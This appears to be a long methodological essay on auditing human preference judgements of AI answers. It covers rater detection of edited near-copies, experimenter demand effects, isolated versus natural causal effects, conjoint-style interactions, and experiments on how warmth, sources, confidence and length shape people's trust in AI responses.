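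Experience may still help indirectly. One of the five frequent users, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, did noticeably worse on articles by Claude than on those by GPT-4o. This suggests that some readers learn the habits of a particular model. If an auditor has GPT-4o rewrite another model's answer, a rater who knows GPT-4o well might recognise its style in only one version. Rewriting twice should prevent this, since GPT-4o then produces both versions, but it doesn't affect the near-copy problem.

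### Missing a swapped choice is not missing an edit

One recent experiment seems to suggest that preference annotators notice very little. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted choice blindness, a psychological method in which people make a choice and the experimenter secretly replaces it with the option they rejected. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened.

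Wu's 50 participants, recruited on Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses side by side. After some choices, they saw a single response on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and had to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had preferred an answer that explained Lucifer's name through the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

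The method tests whether people remember which response they picked and object when the page shows the other one as their choice. Noticing an edit requires them to see how two responses differ while both are on the screen. A rater could see at once that one answer says "certainly" and the other "probably", pick one, and a moment later fail to object when the two are swapped. Wu also excluded responses that were nearly identical character for character, so the pairs were unlike those in a clean audit. The two leaf sentences would have been too similar to include.

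Participants also sometimes noticed something without saying so. In about a third of the swapped trials, the participant's explanation fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that professional labelling platforms often keep both responses visible, which would make a swap much easier to catch.

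For an auditor, the main lesson of the experiment is to be careful about inferring what raters noticed from what they say. If people who suspect a trick often say nothing, a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that raters noticed nothing. Written justifications, which Bharadwaj and colleagues asked most of their raters to give in detail, have the same limitation. A remark that two answers were identical apart from the formatting would be good evidence that the rater had spotted the edit, but a rater could also spot it without mentioning it.

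### What noticing does to people's choices

Learning where a text came from can change how people judge it. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people compared human answers from the question sites Quora and Stack Overflow with answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. A randomly chosen half were told which answer came from AI. People generally preferred the AI answers, and disclosure weakened this preference without reversing it.

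The effect was smaller than the title suggests. In the main analysis of 3,206 choices, disclosure shifted preferences towards the human answer by 0.109 logits, or less than three percentage points. The evidence for even this shift is weak, because the researchers clustered their standard errors by gender, which leaves too few groups for the usual significance tests to be reliable. Joos and colleagues report that other experiments on AI labels conflict. In one, readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label indicated that they had used an AI writing assistant, while a larger one found that labels had no significant effect on credibility.

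Raters who notice an edit learn something about the experiment, whereas people who are told that an AI wrote a text learn something about its writer, which they may reasonably take into account. Psychologists have worried since the 1960s about experimenter demand effects, in which participants guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, so the result reflects their helpfulness.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. They gave randomly chosen participants information about the experiment's purpose, ranging from a hint to a full statement of the hypothesis. Without any information, 33 percent picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. An explicit statement made correct guesses considerably more common but did not increase the experimental effects.

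One of the five resembles a preference audit. Participants chose which of two news items to read, and the researchers varied only the headline and the outlet, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Telling participants that the study was about favouring friendly outlets did not make them favour those outlets more. It seemed to make them do so slightly less in the first survey, but not in the second.

People could sometimes produce the expected result when they were paid to. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. In an experiment about using force against a country developing nuclear weapons, the offer increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on participants from a survey company, who also seemed less attentive.

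*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) reports seven online economics experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money or choosing between gambles. Some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something than usual, and others read that the researchers expected less. These hints shifted behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the shift was not statistically significant. A stronger request, beginning "You will do us a favor if", shifted behaviour by 0.6 standard deviations.

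If raters were split evenly between two responses, 0.13 standard deviations would be about 6.5 percentage points and 0.6 would be 30. A 6.5-point effect would hardly matter for structured responses, which raters strongly favoured in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but it could account for most of the ten-point lead in the leaf example. These conversions give only a rough sense of scale and don't predict what would happen in an audit, because none of the 11 tasks involved choosing between texts.

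An auditor could easily apply this method by telling one group of raters that the researchers expect people to favour the confident answer more than usual, and telling another group that the researchers expect people to favour it less. If raters tend to follow these hints, and any unprompted demand effect is weaker than the effect of the hints, the result without a demand effect lies between the two groups' results. If the confident answer wins in both groups, demand alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

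De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this literature and conclude that demand effects probably have limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This is only partly reassuring for preference audits, because a side-by-side audit shows raters both versions. One of the usual precautions is to show each participant only one version, which Mummolo and Peterson give as a reason why people in surveys find it hard to guess what the researcher wants.

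*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) distinguishes between being aware of a hypothesis, being motivated to confirm it, and having a strategy for doing so. Near-copies make the hypothesis much easier to notice and the strategy simple, since the rater only has to choose the version with more of the cue, or with less. Raters' motivation is uncertain, and so is the direction of any effect. A rater who spots padding may think the researcher expects people to like longer answers and choose the padded one to be polite, or may suspect a trap and reject it to prove they weren't fooled. Some of the preference for shorter responses in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues might have arisen this way, although their results don't show that it did.

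### Testing for it directly

No preference audit seems to have published a direct test of whether its raters could spot the edits, though one would not be difficult to run. Raters would first make their choices as usual, with no mention of editing, and then answer an open question about what they thought the study was for. The researcher would then tell them that some responses had been edited and ask which ones. Asking earlier would put the idea into their heads, which is why Joos and colleagues kept their detection questions until the end.

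The detection stage needs two parts. In the first, raters see single responses, some edited and some not, and flag those they think were edited. This measures whether the edits look unnatural. If the audit compares two rewritten versions, the researcher should also include untouched originals, so that the test can detect whether rewriting itself leaves a recognisable style. In the second part, raters see whole pairs, some from the audit and some from ordinary preference data, and say whether one response is an edited copy of the other. An audit could easily have a d-prime near 0 for single responses and a very high one for pairs.

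Comparing the cue's effect among raters who noticed the edit and raters who didn't would not isolate the effect of noticing, because the two groups would differ in other ways. Suppose that half of all raters read carefully. Careful readers choose the confident answer 50 percent of the time and notice the edit 80 percent of the time, while hasty readers choose it 70 percent of the time and notice the edit 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that noticing doesn't affect anyone's choice. Raters who noticed the edit would still choose the confident answer 54 percent of the time, and those who didn't would choose it 66 percent of the time, because most of those who noticed were careful readers.

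The problem also arises when comparing different edits, because a bigger change is easier to notice and may also have a bigger effect on choices. In the LinkedIn experiment, more detailed instructions to the AI made posts seem more trustworthy and the alterations easier to detect, so a simple comparison would link detection to trust even if detection had no effect on trust. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports another example, in which researchers edited AI-written scientific text. Those who believed they could recognise AI writing changed more of it, but this difference was no longer robust once the analysis controlled for their confidence and how readable they found the text.

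Mummolo and Peterson avoided part of the problem by identifying people who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment and then observing them in the next. The second experiment's effect was six percentage points larger among these people, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the average result by two or three points. The second experiment's materials cannot influence who counts as a good guesser, but good guessers may still differ from other people in how they react to a cue.

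Random disclosure would address this more directly. Before the raters start choosing, the researcher would tell a random half of them that one response in each pair is an edited copy of the other. The halves would contain similar proportions of careful readers and frequent AI users, so any difference in the cue's effect beyond chance would be due to the disclosure. The researcher could also tell a third group which cue had been changed, to separate the effect of knowing about the edit from the effect of knowing the hypothesis.

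Finding no difference would still be ambiguous, because the raters who received no information might have noticed the edits anyway. The detection questions help by measuring how many raters in each group noticed. If disclosure raised that share from 40 to 90 percent and lowered the confident answer's share of choices by 5 points, the effect among raters who noticed only because of the disclosure would be about 10 points. This assumes that disclosure affects choices only by making raters notice the edits. It might also make them more suspicious or careful in general, so the figure would be an estimate of the effect of noticing spontaneously, and perhaps too high.

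An auditor could also make sure that no rater sees both versions of an answer. One group of raters would compare the confident leaf answer with an unrelated answer to the same question, and another group would compare the hesitant version with that same unrelated answer. The difference between the groups' preferences would show the effect of the confident wording. But the two answers in each pair would also differ in many other ways, so the wording might affect raters more or less than it does when they compare near-copies.

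## Why can a cue's effect depend on what else differs between the responses?

An answer with headings is usually longer than one without. To measure how headings affect raters' preferences, a researcher can compare two answers that differ only in their headings, or compare typical answers with headings to typical answers without them. The two comparisons can give different results even if the edits are perfect and the same people rate both.

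### Isolated and natural effects

Two papers on how readers react to text define these comparisons exactly. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, define the natural effect, and Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the isolated effect. Both papers divide a text into one attribute, which is either present or absent, and everything else about the text. Let Y(1, c) be a reader's reaction to a text that has the attribute and whose other features are c. Let Y(0, c) be the reaction to a text with the same other features but without the attribute. Then:

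Natural effect = average of Y(1, c) over the c found in texts with the attribute − average of Y(0, c) over the c found in texts without it

Isolated effect = average of Y(1, c) − Y(0, c), with c following the same distribution, P*, in both terms

An attribute's natural effect differs from its isolated effect because of aliasing, which means that the attribute tends to occur with other features that also affect readers. In the 2023 paper's example, optimism usually comes with positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of positive emotion's effect. The isolated effect excludes that part because positive emotion is equally common on both sides of the comparison.

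An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose that each answer competes with the same rival, and that Y is the percentage of raters who choose it. A short answer without headings gets 40 percent. Headings add 5 points and length adds 10, and neither changes what the other is worth. Long answers make up 80 percent of the answers with headings but only 30 percent of those without. The average results are:

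- with headings: 40 + 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 53 percent
- without headings: 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 43 percent

The natural effect of headings is therefore 10 points, but the isolated effect is only 5. The other 5 points come from length.

Predicting which answers win, knowing only whether they have headings, requires the natural effect, while predicting what happens when headings are added to finished answers without lengthening them requires the isolated effect. A developer who plans to tell a model to use headings may need neither, because the instruction could also make the answers longer, and the increase may not match the length difference in the existing data.

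Mixing up the two can lead to a bad correction. If a developer saw the 10-point difference in a log and penalised headings by that amount, the penalty would be twice the effect of headings. Short answers with headings would lose more points than the headings had gained them, and long answers without headings would keep the whole advantage of their length.

Lin and colleagues have argued for estimating each kind of effect. In 2023 they preferred natural effects, because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and its effect without that emotion may be hard to interpret. In 2025 they wanted to separate a feature's effect from the effects of features that accompany it. If machine-written texts with factual errors also tend to be inflammatory, nobody can tell from the combined effect on readers whether to act against the errors, the inflammatory language or both.

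Whether a preference audit should measure a cue's isolated effect depends on the cue. Headings are easy to add without making a response longer. Length is hard to separate from content, as the edits by Bharadwaj and colleagues showed, so an "isolated effect of length" may be the effect of padding. People rarely mean padding when they say that raters like long answers.

Lin and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that texts with and without the attribute must both be possible for every combination of the other features. If no short answer in a data set has headings, the data contain no evidence about how headings affect raters' judgments of short answers. An audit can construct such answers, but then its result is about a combination that raters of the real data never see.

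### A choice of question

An experiment that assigns materials to people at random can recover either the isolated effect or the natural effect, and both are causal. Political scientists who study discrimination have debated this point, and *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) rejects the view that the natural effect is a mere correlation. Holding everything else equal is therefore a choice about which question to answer, and sound causal inference does not require it.

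Leavitt reanalysed an experiment with a Spanish-language campaign to test whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate. The effect of the candidate's ethnicity was indistinguishable from zero when all other traits were held equal, but positive when traits associated with ethnicity could vary along with it.

Part of Leavitt's case concerns what race is. On one view, a racial category consists partly of the traits people associate with it, so removing all those traits would remove part of what the researcher set out to study. This argument applies less well to headings, because length is not part of what a heading is. It applies better to a cue such as thoroughness, which hardly exists without length and detail.

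Leavitt also describes intermediate comparisons, which hold some traits fixed and let others vary. An auditor could similarly compare a response with a longer one that is equally accurate but includes the extra detail that usually comes with length. The result might be closer to what a developer wants to know about length than either the isolated effect or the fully natural one.

### When one feature changes what another is worth

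In the headings example, headings help long and short answers equally, so the isolated effect is 5 points whatever the mix of the two. If headings instead helped only long answers, by 8 points, there would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another.

The isolated effect now depends on P*, the distribution chosen for the other features. Lin and colleagues suggest that a practical choice is to take it either from the whole collection or from only the texts that have the attribute. If half of all answers have headings, 55 percent of the whole collection is long, and the isolated effect is 4.4 points. Among the answers with headings, 80 percent are long, and the effect is 6.4 points, which is also correct because it describes a different set of answers.

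Political scientists meet this problem in conjoint experiments, where people choose between two profiles, such as imaginary candidates, whose attributes the researcher picks at random. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For an attribute that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is:

AMCE = Σ E[Y(1, t) − Y(0, t)] × Pr(t), summed over every combination t

Here t is a combination of the profile's other attributes and all of its rival's attributes. For each combination, the formula weights the average effect of adding the attribute, E[Y(1, t) − Y(0, t)], by how often that combination occurs, Pr(t). The AMCE is therefore an isolated effect, with Pr(t) as P*.

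Suppose confident wording adds 12 points to a correct answer's share of choices but subtracts 4 points from a visibly wrong answer's share. The average effect then depends on the mix of answers, even if raters' preferences stay the same. In a test set with equal numbers of each, it is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 points. In a collection where 90 percent of answers are correct, it is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 4 = 10.4 points. If fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct, it would be negative.

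De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the gap between two such averages depends on how strong the interactions are and how much the two mixes differ. In the example, the effect of confidence is 16 points larger in a correct answer than in a wrong one, and the share of correct answers differs by 0.4 between the test set and the collection. The product, 6.4 points, is the difference between the two averages, 4 and 10.4. If either the 16 points or the 0.4 were zero, the test set would give the correct average effect for the collection.

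### A null result that became two opposite effects

Researchers often choose Pr(t) without much thought. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 percent of conjoint studies used a uniform distribution. This makes every combination of attributes equally likely, including some that hardly exist in the real world.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. In it, 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates, who differed in 13 attributes such as gender, age, party and policy positions. Two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, but de la Cuesta and colleagues could classify only three of 296 real Republican legislators that way. They therefore recalculated the effect of being a woman for candidates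 whose mix of attributes matched that of real members of Congress, with a separate mix for each party.

| Office | Uniform profiles | Realistic Republicans | Realistic Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | −0.09 points | −1.98 points | +5.69 points |
| President | −2.42 points | similar | similar |

For congressional candidates, uniform profiles gave a null result for gender, but realistic profiles showed a disadvantage for Republican women and an advantage for Democratic women. The effect for Democrats was about as large as the effect of experience in office. For presidential candidates, the two sets of profiles differed just as much, but the result barely changed because gender interacted little with the other attributes. An audit with odd combinations of cues can therefore still give the right answer if those cues don't interact with the one under study.

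The reversal is less certain than it looks from the table. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers, treated it as true, and simulated the experiments that produced the table's figures. They did not run a new experiment with realistic candidates. The narrow margins of error therefore leave out uncertainty about the model itself. When they estimated the effects from the original answers, the result for Democratic congressional candidates was similar, at 6.17 points, but the margins were much wider. With both offices combined, neither party's estimate was clearly different from zero.

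In their breakdown of the gap for Democrats, party accounted for less than 20 percent. The rest came from many attributes that each made a small difference, such as the candidate's position on defence, which contributed about 1.6 points. An auditor who adjusted only for the most obvious feature, such as whether an answer is correct, might likewise miss most of the gap between the audit and real data.

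Effects can also differ between two natural collections of text. Lin and colleagues studied crowdworkers' judgements of whether comments from Reddit and Gab, another social network, were hate speech. They found that the effects of language on these judgements differed significantly between the two sites. A cue's effect in one company's preference data may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another's.

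A single-factor audit has a far more unusual mix of attributes than a conjoint experiment with uniform profiles. The mix includes the rival's attributes, and because the audit compares near-copies, the rival in every pair matches the edited response in everything but the cue. This would matter even if raters gave confidence the same value in every answer, because of how values turn into choices.

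### The same cue in a close pair and a lopsided one

The table applies the Bradley-Terry curve to a cue worth 0.4 logits, in responses that are otherwise better or worse than their rivals.

| Quality gap before the cue | Win rate without the cue | Win rate with the cue | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits behind | 11.9% | 16.8% | 4.9 |
| 1 logit behind | 26.9% | 35.4% | 8.5 |
| Tied | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
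| 1 logit ahead | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 |
| 2 logits ahead | 88.1% | 91.7% | 3.6 |

The cue adds 9.9 points in a tied pair but only 3.6 when the response is already two logits ahead. It adds the same utility in both cases, so there is no interaction on the utility scale. When one response is clearly better, most raters will choose it even without the cue, so the cue can change few choices.

Near-copies are close to tied by construction, so audits that use them measure about the largest win-rate effect that a cue of a given value can have. If a cue added 10 points in such an audit, it would add only about 4 points on average in a real collection where, apart from the cue, half the pairs favoured the response with the cue by two logits and half favoured the other response by two logits. The audit's figure would be correct for its own pairs but more than twice the cue's average effect in the collection.

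Two features can also interact in logits but not in percentage points. Suppose a cue adds exactly 5 points both to a response that wins 50 percent of the time and to one that wins 90 percent. It raises the log-odds of winning by 0.20 logits for the first response and 0.75 for the second. Because an interaction can depend on the scale, a report of one should give the scale it used. De la Cuesta and colleagues start from a model of utility but estimate effects in percentage points, which are easier to interpret.

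The curve can shrink an effect but can't reverse it by itself. If confidence has a fixed positive value and raters' choices are equally random in every pair, confidence will raise the win rate in every pair, if only slightly. So the curve alone can't explain why gender has opposite effects in the two parties, or why confidence helps correct answers and hurts wrong ones in the invented case.

De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on how much voters favour candidates of their own party, but the result is harder to interpret. Belonging to the voter's party was worth about 62 points when the voter saw each other attribute 20 percent of the time, and about 38 points when the voter saw each one 80 percent of the time. Most of the drop came from learning the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending. Voters may have used party to guess these positions and needed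 it less once they knew them. But policy positions also make some candidates much more attractive than others, which leaves fewer near-ties for party to decide. This would reduce the effect of party even if voters valued it just as much.

The same ambiguity could arise with raters of AI answers. Confident wording may sway them less when the answers also differ in accuracy, either because they no longer need confidence as a sign of accuracy or because the difference in accuracy already determines most of their choices.

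### Which scale matters for a reward model

The share of labels in a data set that a cue has changed is measured in percentage points and depends on how many pairs are close. For the reward model trained on those labels, logits are more informative.

If confidence adds 0.4 logits in every pair, a reward model that fits the data well will score a confident response about 0.4 higher, whether the training pairs were close or lopsided. But lopsided pairs provide less information about the cue. For small effects, the information in one choice is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate. That product is 0.25 in a tied pair but about 0.105 with a two-logit gap, so a developer would need about 2.4 times as many lopsided pairs to estimate the cue's effect equally well.

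When the developer tunes the language model, any response can gain the extra 0.4, however good or bad it is otherwise. A cue that changed few labels could therefore still noticeably affect the finished model. So we cannot conclude that a cue is harmless from a small win-rate effect in real data, or that it is dangerous from a large one in an audit of near-copies.

This reasoning assumes that the reward model can tell the cue apart from the features that accompany it. If headings and length nearly always came together in the training pairs, many ways of dividing the credit between them would fit the labels almost equally well. The reward model might then give headings some of the credit that belongs to length. It would still score ordinary answers correctly, but it would score a short answer with headings too highly, and tuning could push the language model towards such answers.

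A cue's effect in logits may also vary between kinds of pairs, because logits measure a difference in value relative to the randomness in raters' choices. Raters may choose more consistently between near-copies than between unrelated answers. If the randomness were twice as great for ordinary pairs, a cue that adds 0.4 logits between near-copies would add only 0.2 in ordinary pairs, even if raters valued it equally in both. The response with the cue would then win an otherwise tied pair 55 percent of the time instead of 59.9. Converting an audit's result into logits corrects for the curve but not for this difference in randomness. Economists have debated a closely related problem for three decades.

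### Heckman and Siegelman's criticism of hiring audits

In a hiring audit, researchers send employers pairs of applicants who have matching qualifications but differ in, say, race. If employers choose the white applicant more often, the usual conclusion is that they discriminate. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that this may not follow even when the matching is perfect.

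Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, sets out the argument with a simple hiring rule. An employer hires anyone whose productivity seems to exceed a threshold. Productivity is the sum of the qualifications that the researchers have matched and other qualities that they have not. Suppose that these other qualities have the same average in both groups but vary more in one, and that the employer holds both groups to the same threshold. With a variance of 1 in one group and 2.25 in the other, as in Heckman's graph, and a normal distribution in both, the hiring rates are:

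| Matched qualifications | Less variable group | More variable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the threshold | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 unit above the threshold | 84.1% | 74.8% |

If the applicants' matched qualifications are weak, they need exceptional other qualities to be hired, and these are more common in the more variable group. If the matched qualifications are strong, only very poor other qualities can rule an applicant out, and these are also more common in that group. An audit could therefore seem to find discrimination against either group, depending only on how well qualified the researchers made the applicants. Heckman says that audits can find discrimination when none exists and can also hide it when it does.

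The same thing could happen in a preference audit that compares confident and hesitant versions of an answer, each against an unrelated rival answer. Suppose raters value the two versions equally on average but disagree more about the confident one, because some find it impressive and others find it arrogant. If the numbers matched Heckman's example, the confident version would do about nine points better than the hesitant one against a strong rival and about nine points worse against a weak one. Depending on the rival, an auditor could report that raters like or dislike confidence, even though on average they value both versions equally.

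Comparing the two versions directly with each other avoids this particular error. If they are equally good on average and opinions vary symmetrically, raters will split evenly between them, however much they disagree. Near-copies therefore work well for testing whether a cue has any effect on average, but they don't reliably measure how much it changes choices in ordinary pairs.

### Replies to the criticism

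Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* proposes correcting for the difference in variance by using applications of different quality. If one group's unobserved qualities vary more, a better CV will raise that group's chances of passing the threshold by less. Researchers can therefore compare how much good qualifications help each group to estimate how much more one group varies than the other, and then estimate discrimination separately. The method assumes that employers apply a threshold rule, that the unobserved qualities follow a particular distribution and, most importantly, that the qualifications are worth the same in both groups.

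Neumark applied the correction to an American study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious CVs with typically black or white names. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the applicants with white names, and about 3 percentage points fewer of those with black names. A better CV raised the white callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent but the black rate only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, which would fit a larger variance for black applicants. The correction increased the estimated effect of discrimination to between 5 and 9 percentage points. But the evidence that the variances differed was weak, so the study does not show that the correction was necessary.

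Neumark argues that the corrected effect should hold for real employers, whereas the part due to variance is an artefact of giving all applicants a narrow range of qualifications. A similar argument favours the utility scale for preference audits, because the value raters place on confidence is more likely to hold for other pairs than a win rate, which also depends on the rival response the auditor chose.

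Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, then applied the correction to ten studies. All seven estimates for housing still showed discrimination, but only six of the thirteen for jobs did. In a Belgian study, Turkish applicants' callback rate had been 8.2 points lower than that of other applicants. The corrected estimate was 4.4 points in their favour, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords have less to guess about applicants, since they may care about little besides the ability to pay, whereas a CV omits many things that matter to an employer.

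Some of the job results lost statistical significance because the correction made the estimates less precise. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the estimated disadvantage went from 7.3 to 7.6 points, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8. There was no evidence that the variances differed in that case, so the original estimate may well have been sound. Neumark and Rich also report that other researchers who applied the correction mostly found little or no change. The criticism is correct in principle, but how much it matters has to be checked for each study.

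They add that this bias would not arise if the fictitious applicants had the same range of qualifications as the real ones. This supports drawing an audit's response pairs from its target distribution.

An auditor could also use the correction by varying the quality of the answers as well as their confidence. Suppose a given improvement in quality led to fewer extra choices for confident answers than for hesitant ones. Raters might disagree more about confident answers, or there might be a real interaction, in which raters care less about quality when the tone is confident. With only one kind of improvement, the auditor couldn't tell these explanations apart. Neumark's remedy is to vary several qualities at once. Greater disagreement should weaken the effects of accuracy, relevance and clarity on the utility scale by the same proportion, whereas an interaction would probably affect some of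 them more than others.

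## Which cues interact when people judge AI answers?

Few studies have varied two features of an AI answer independently and shown the results to people. Most of those studies measured trust in the AI, perceived accuracy (how likely people think the answer is to be right) or reliance (whether people adopt the AI's answer as their own), rather than which of two answers people think is better. One of these measures can change without another changing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports in its title that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. An interaction between two features in their effect on trust or reliance is therefore only indirect evidence about preference.

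### Explanations, sources and correctness

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied three features at once. They recruited 308 American adults on Prolific, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got the questions right. Before answering each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

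| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

The effect of sources depended on whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. In logits, the effect of sources was 0.83 lower for wrong answers than for correct ones (standard error 0.27). An audit that used only correct answers would have missed the drop in agreement with wrong answers, which is the more useful finding.

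Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues report an interaction between explanations and correctness for participants' own accuracy, but this largely follows from how accuracy is scored. Participants are right when they agree with a correct answer and wrong when they agree with a wrong one, so anything that increases agreement with both kinds of answer will raise accuracy on the first and lower it on the second.

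Explanations and sources interacted in participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well Theta justified its answer, but showed no significant interaction for agreement. For correct answers, an explanation raised the justification rating by 2.94 points when there were no sources but by only 1.54 when there were (interaction −1.41, standard error 0.19). The scale's ceiling may exaggerate this interaction. If the separate effects of explanations and sources had simply added up, the average rating for an answer with both would have been 7.39, above the maximum of 7.

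Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at over two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the answers that had self-contradictory explanations 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. But the researchers did not plant the contradictions, and the three questions where they happened to arise may have differed from the rest in other ways.

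### Warmth, praise and personal touches

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. They then talked to an AI assistant that made the same points in every condition to argue that the experts were exaggerating. Some participants got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis, and some got one that explained its points through their own job or hobbies, which the paper calls contextualization. Others got both features or neither. The study measured persuasion by how far a participant's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

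The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor contextualization, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced its effect by 7.2 points and contextualization alone by 7.1, each with a standard error of 3.3. The difference between the assistant with both features and the plain one was too small to detect, although the separate reductions add up to about 14 points. The interaction was 11.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20.

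Warmth made an otherwise plain assistant less persuasive, but by these estimates it would make a contextualized one about 4 points more persuasive. A study that varied only warmth could therefore have found either effect, depending on which assistant it used. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment had a good chance of detecting only interactions at least slightly larger than the one it found, and significant results from such experiments tend to be overestimates. The interaction did not extend to the other outcomes. In every condition, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, and neither feature detectably changed trust.

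Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar reversal. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone, and either took their side or kept presenting both sides. Averaged over the two tones, taking the participant's side made no difference to how authentic the chatbot seemed. But when the chatbot gave praise, taking sides lowered its authenticity rating from 4.03 to 3.55 out of 7, and when it was neutral, taking sides raised the rating from 3.71 to 4.09. The evidence for this interaction is modest (p = .033). The evidence for a link to trust is weaker still, because it comes from a statistical model that treats authenticity as the cause of changes in trust, although authenticity was not randomly assigned.

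*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) crossed warmth with correctness. 199 people answered six difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they could also search the web. The warm chatbot's answers were rewrites of the neutral chatbot's, with an opening "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly closing line. The paper concludes that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers. However, the estimated effect was almost the same size for wrong answers (0.72 logits, p = .030) as for correct ones (0.66, p = .057), although only the effect on wrong answers passed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more agreeable whether the chatbot was right or wrong. There could still be a real difference between the two effects, since each estimate had a standard error of about a third of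 a logit.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report an even plainer null result for the interaction between warmth and competence (p = .900). They had 58 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show one of three levels of each trait. Between the lowest and highest levels, competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale and warmth raised it by 0.6.

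The experiment doesn't establish whether the effects of warmth and competence simply add. The published standard errors imply a margin of about 0.7 points either way on how much the effect of going from lowest to highest warmth differs between highly competent and incompetent chatbots. That margin is larger than warmth's whole average effect, so the experiment is compatible with warmth mattering much more when the chatbot is competent, or much less. Showing that the effects add would require an interval narrow enough to rule out any interaction large enough to matter, and that would take far more people.

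### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied confidence and length together. The AI said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Both confident wording and longer explanations raised these estimates. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and longer explanations did not help.

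These average effects don't show whether confidence matters more in a short answer than in a long one. Such an interaction would be hard to interpret with these materials, because telling the model to sound unsure can also change what it says. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 this instruction for a physics explanation, it invented a reason for doubt by suggesting that two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions. A long explanation has more room for such additions, so the instruction may change the content of long answers more than short ones.

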